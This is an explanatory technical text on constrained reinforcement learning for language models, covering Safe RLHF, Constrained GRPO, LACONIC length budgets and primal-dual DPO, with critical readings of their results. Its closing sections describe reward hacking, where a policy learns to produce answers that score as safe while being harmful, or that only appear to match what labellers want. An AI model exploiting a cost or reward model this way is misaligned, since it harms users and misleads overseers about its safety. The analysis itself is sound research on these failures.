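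Five seeds are too few to establish reliability even in simulation. If all five runs of a method meet the limit, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. More seeds would narrow that range only for the simulated robot, because they change the network's starting weights and the random events during training, but not the robot's mass, the floor's grip or joint wear.

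## Constraints in the training of language models

Harm in a language model's answer, unlike a collision in a simulator, is a matter of judgement, so its cost usually comes from a second model trained to predict human labels. Other costs, such as the length of an answer, are easy to measure. The same multiplier methods work with both kinds, but a limit on a learned score controls harm only to the extent that the score measures it accurately.

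### Responses as trajectories

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt is the start state, the prompt plus the text so far is the current state, and the next token is the action. The full response is the trajectory. Programs typically score only the finished response, so the cost return is simply an average over prompts x and responses y:

J_c(π) = E[ c(x, y) ]

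The cost c can be a harm score, a length or a rule violation. The limit b has the same units as the cost of one response and needs no adjustment for the discount factor γ.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its reward from a reward model, which is trained on pairs of responses that people have compared. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response y to y' for a prompt x with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Most implementations also penalise the policy's KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before RLHF.

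### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought constrained reinforcement learning into this process. Crowdworkers ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The workers also labelled a response "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

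The labels make it possible to set a limit, because rankings determine only the differences between costs, and adding 10 to every cost would leave the fit unchanged. The cost model also learns from the labels to make σ(c) match the probability that a response is unsafe, so a cost of 0 marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, and a cost of −3 corresponds to a probability of about 5%.

Dai and colleagues first required a cost of at most 0 for every response to every prompt. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, J_c(π) ≤ −d, where the user picks d. PPO-Lagrangian enforces the limit. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) gives the loss, which divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues did for robots. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty.

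The experiments trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. Each round used new human labels to train the reward and cost models. Dai and colleagues report that human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful. In *BeaverTails* (2023), the same kind of training shifted the whole distribution of Alpaca-7B's cost scores on adversarial prompts towards lower costs, but such a shift doesn't cap the cost of any one response.

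### Targets for the reward score

Also in 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to deal with errors in the reward model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score that model gives, but people may not prefer the resulting answers. For rewards made up of several components, Moskovitz and colleagues set a threshold for each component and used Lagrange multipliers to adjust the weights.

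*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. The researchers first train several policies to maximise the reward score and compare the results with a separate "gold" model that stands in for human judgement. From these runs they take the most cautious estimate of the "proxy point", the score beyond which further gains are no longer trustworthy. The final policy is then trained to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the original model. The objective does not reward a higher score, which would only move the policy further from the original model. The drawback is that finding the proxy point requires extra training runs and a trusted evaluator.

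### Constrained GRPO

PPO needs a value network, which for a language model may be as large as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids this by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt and standardising their rewards:

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds costs and learned multipliers to Group Relative Policy Optimization. Each cost is 1 if the response breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so a limit of 0.01 allows violations in up to 1% of responses. The weights on the reward and the costs always sum to 1.

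The obvious approach is to combine reward and cost first and standardise the result. With S as the combined score and σ_R, σ_C and σ_S as the standard deviations within the group, the effective weights on the standardised reward and cost are

λ_R σ_R / σ_S and λ_C σ_C / σ_S

Suppose half the responses in a large group earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, while 1% break a rule and incur a cost of 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the reward and about 0.1 for the cost. If the multipliers are equal and reward and cost are uncorrelated, their effective weights are 0.98 and 0.20, so the reward counts about five times as much as the cost. If the cost's multiplier is instead nine times the reward's, the weights become 0.49 and 0.87, so the cost counts only about 1.8 times as much as the reward.

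Groups are small in practice, which makes the weights erratic. At a violation rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no violation, so the cost has no effect on them. In a group with one violation, the cost's standard deviation is 0.33, so with equal multipliers the reward counts only 1.5 times as much as the cost.

Girgis and colleagues instead standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them, so the multipliers are the actual weights, but this changes the objective. In the large group above, the original Lagrangian with equal multipliers penalises a violation as much as losing a reward of 1. After separate standardisation, the violation counts five times as much, because it is ten standard deviations of cost, while a reward of 1 is two standard deviations of reward. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian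 and defend it as more stable. The multiplier update still compares the raw violation rate with the limit, so the change probably affects how much reward the final policy earns more than whether it meets the limit.

The first test was a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery above 10%. Each violation rate had a limit of 1%. Over 512,000 episodes and five seeds, standardising the reward and cost terms separately let both violation rates rise towards the limit and made training steadier. Combining the terms before standardising them pushed both rates close to zero early on and kept them there, even though the multipliers were small, because the distortion gave the costs too much weight. In a test with fixed weights, a weight of only 0.01 on lava eliminated nearly all visits to it.

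In the second test, a model with three billion parameters learned to plan car trajectories from images. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar goals, and three constraints each had to hold in 99% of scenes. The first stage of the test used real scenes, and the second used synthetic scenes in which the car started out of position. The table shows compliance in the first stage and the benchmark's overall score for both stages.

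| Method | No at-fault collision | Within drivable area | Correct direction | Score, stage 1 | Score, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

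Separate standardisation beat combining first on every measure in the table, but its policy missed all three limits, though only very narrowly on direction. PPO-Lagrangian met one limit, had fewer collisions and did better in the second stage. When the reward was instead set to zero after any violation, GRPO scored 0.612 in the first stage, worse than without reinforcement learning.

The third test used school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints set minimum rates for correct answers, correct formatting and whole-number results. Girgis and colleagues chose a different correctness limit for each model size, because an unreachable limit leaves no feasible policy:

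| Model size (parameters) | Correctness limit | Standardised first | Combined first | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 64.0% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 75.1% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 73.1% | 89.1% |

The paper reports that training met every limit, and calls the drop in accuracy on the test problems small. However, the middle model stayed within its limit of 10% wrong answers only on the problems it was trained on, and got 20% of the test problems wrong.

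Girgis and colleagues also warn that one infeasible constraint can stall progress on all the others. Its multiplier keeps rising, which shrinks all the other weights if the weights must sum to 1.

### LACONIC: a budget for response length

Models trained to reason often write far more than necessary. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) limit the average number of tokens per response to a budget b. They chose an average because a competition problem needs more tokens than simple arithmetic.

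In the standard Lagrangian, a response of length L has a cost of (L − b)/b, where b is the length budget. Whenever the multiplier λ is positive, this rewards shortening every response, including those already within the budget. In one run, the average length fell below 10 tokens and training accuracy dropped from 40% to 8% before the model recovered.

Part of the cause may be that LACONIC combines reward and cost before standardising. If all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards are equal and their combined scores differ only because of length. Standardising then scales these differences to unit variance, however small λ is.

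LACONIC therefore uses two different costs:

policy update: reward − λ · max(0, (L − b)/b)

multiplier update: λ ← λ + step × (average L/b − 1), kept between 0 and a cap

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, responses of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens both have zero cost in the policy update, and one of 3,000 tokens has a cost of 0.5. The multiplier λ is still updated from the true average, so it falls to zero once the model stays under budget.

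The cap prevents a short wrong answer from scoring higher than a long correct one. If a correct answer earns 1, the budget is b tokens and no response can exceed L_max tokens, a cap of b/(L_max − b) is low enough. For a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, this cap is 1.

The clipped cost does not exactly match the original problem, because it penalises a long response even when short ones bring the average within budget. Liu and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to a policy that meets the limit and loses at most b/L_max of reward. In this example the bound is 0.5, or 50 percentage points of accuracy, so the guarantee is weak. The proof also assumes that average length changes smoothly with λ, so it does not cover jumps like the one in the courier example at λ = 0.6.

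The measured results are much better than the bound. DeepScaleR, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 51.1% of problems correctly across four mathematics benchmarks, using 5,176 tokens on average. After training with different budgets and no other changes to the settings, it gave these results:

| Budget | Correct answers | Average tokens in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
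| 1,750 | 49.1% | 2,410 |
| 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

With the largest budget, the model used less than half the tokens and lost under one percentage point of accuracy. GRPO without a budget reached only 48.4% accuracy, with 3,484 tokens. Fixed multipliers did worse than LACONIC did with a budget of 1,000. A multiplier of 0.01 gave 45.6% at 2,897 tokens, and a multiplier of 0.05 gave 41.5% at 1,528.

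Yet every test average was over budget, by 23% at the top of the table and 64% at the bottom. The average stayed near the budget during training, but training limited responses to 4,000 tokens, whereas the test allowed 32,000. The test also gave equal weight to a benchmark of hard competition problems, on which the model trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens averaged 3,976 per response. A user who needs a certain average length in deployment would have to train on similar prompts with a similar maximum length, or set a lower budget.

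A larger model, Qwen3-8B, came closer to its budget of 1,000 tokens, using 1,096 in the test. It answered 52.2% of problems correctly, compared with 55.0% for GRPO, which used 2,042 tokens. Liu and colleagues tested only a single constraint, and only on models trained on mathematics.

### Primal-dual DPO: a harm limit without a separate reward model

Safe RLHF trains three models: one for reward, one for cost and the language model itself. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce this to two. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the best policy for a reward r, with a KL penalty of strength β, satisfies

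r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

The extra term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so a model trained with DPO already contains the reward differences. Du and colleagues first train such a model on the helpfulness rankings. For a given λ, the best policy for r − λc satisfies the same equation with r − λc in place of r. Solving for c gives the cost in terms of this policy and the first model. Du and colleagues then train this policy as a second model so that the implied cost fits the harmlessness rankings.

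In the full algorithm, people then label new responses as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm uses the labels to estimate the average cost and update λ. Du and colleagues assume strict feasibility and prove that the reward gap and the violation shrink towards zero with enough updates and labels and sufficiently varied preference data. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all those the algorithm visits. The bound grows with the number of possible prompts and responses, which is extremely large for text of up to 512 tokens.

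The tested programs differ from the one in the theorem. Most runs use a fixed λ of 1, 2, 3 or 4, so they enforce no particular limit. The adaptive version starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and trains for 20 more steps, using a public cost model instead of human labels to update λ. Du and colleagues report that this takes less than an hour and clearly improves the model. On the safety test set, it still does worse than Beaver-v3, a Safe RLHF model that needs much more memory to train.

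They also varied the limit of the adaptive version. A different cost model from the one that set λ scored the results:

| Cost limit | Measured cost | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | 3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | 5.6 | 1.7 |

A looser limit raised both cost and helpfulness, as expected. But the measured cost exceeded the limit in three of the four runs, and moving the limit by 0.005 changed helpfulness by almost 6 points. With only 20 training steps, much of that change could be noise. The table is also hard to reconcile with the reported improvement, because the same two scoring models gave the version with a fixed λ of 3 a cost of −10.6 and a helpfulness of 0.1, both better than the adaptive version's scores at 1.495, the limit Du and colleagues recommend.

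### What a limit on a learned cost guarantees

If training succeeds, the cost model's average score over the training prompts and the policy's own responses is at most b. Single responses can still score far above b. Du and colleagues list a cost limit of −3 for Beaver-v3. A policy with a cost of −4 on 95% of responses and 16 on the other 5% meets that limit exactly, because the safe responses offset the harmful ones. If no score can be below −10, up to 70% of responses could score 0, the boundary between safe and unsafe, as long as the other 30% scored −10.

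A cost of 0 or 1, as in Constrained GRPO, prevents this offsetting. The average cost is then the violation rate, but all the permitted violations may still come from one kind of prompt. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF that replace the limit on the average. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both methods depend on the cost they are given, as do the stricter limits on robot episodes.

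The cost model's own errors are a separate problem. The true average cost is

J_c(π) + E[ true cost − score ]

where the second term averages over the policy's own responses. A designer can estimate this term with human labels before training, but training changes it. When the limit is binding, the most profitable responses are those that earn a high reward and get too low a cost score, so the policy learns to produce more of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same effect for rewards: strong optimisation turns small errors into systematic exploitation once the policy leaves the region where the score is reliable. More samples make the estimate of J_c(π) more precise but don't reduce this error, so a tolerance or margin based on sampling noise doesn't cover it.

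Limiting the cost score leaves less incentive to exploit the cost model's errors than minimising it does, because training stops pushing the score down once the policy is safely below the limit. The KL penalty also helps by keeping responses similar to those the cost model was trained on. Safe RLHF's repeated rounds help more, because people label the current model's responses and their labels help correct the cost model's errors.

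Human labels can also be wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. Even if a cost model reproduces every label, a policy that satisfies the limit under that model can still give answers whose harm the labellers failed to recognise.
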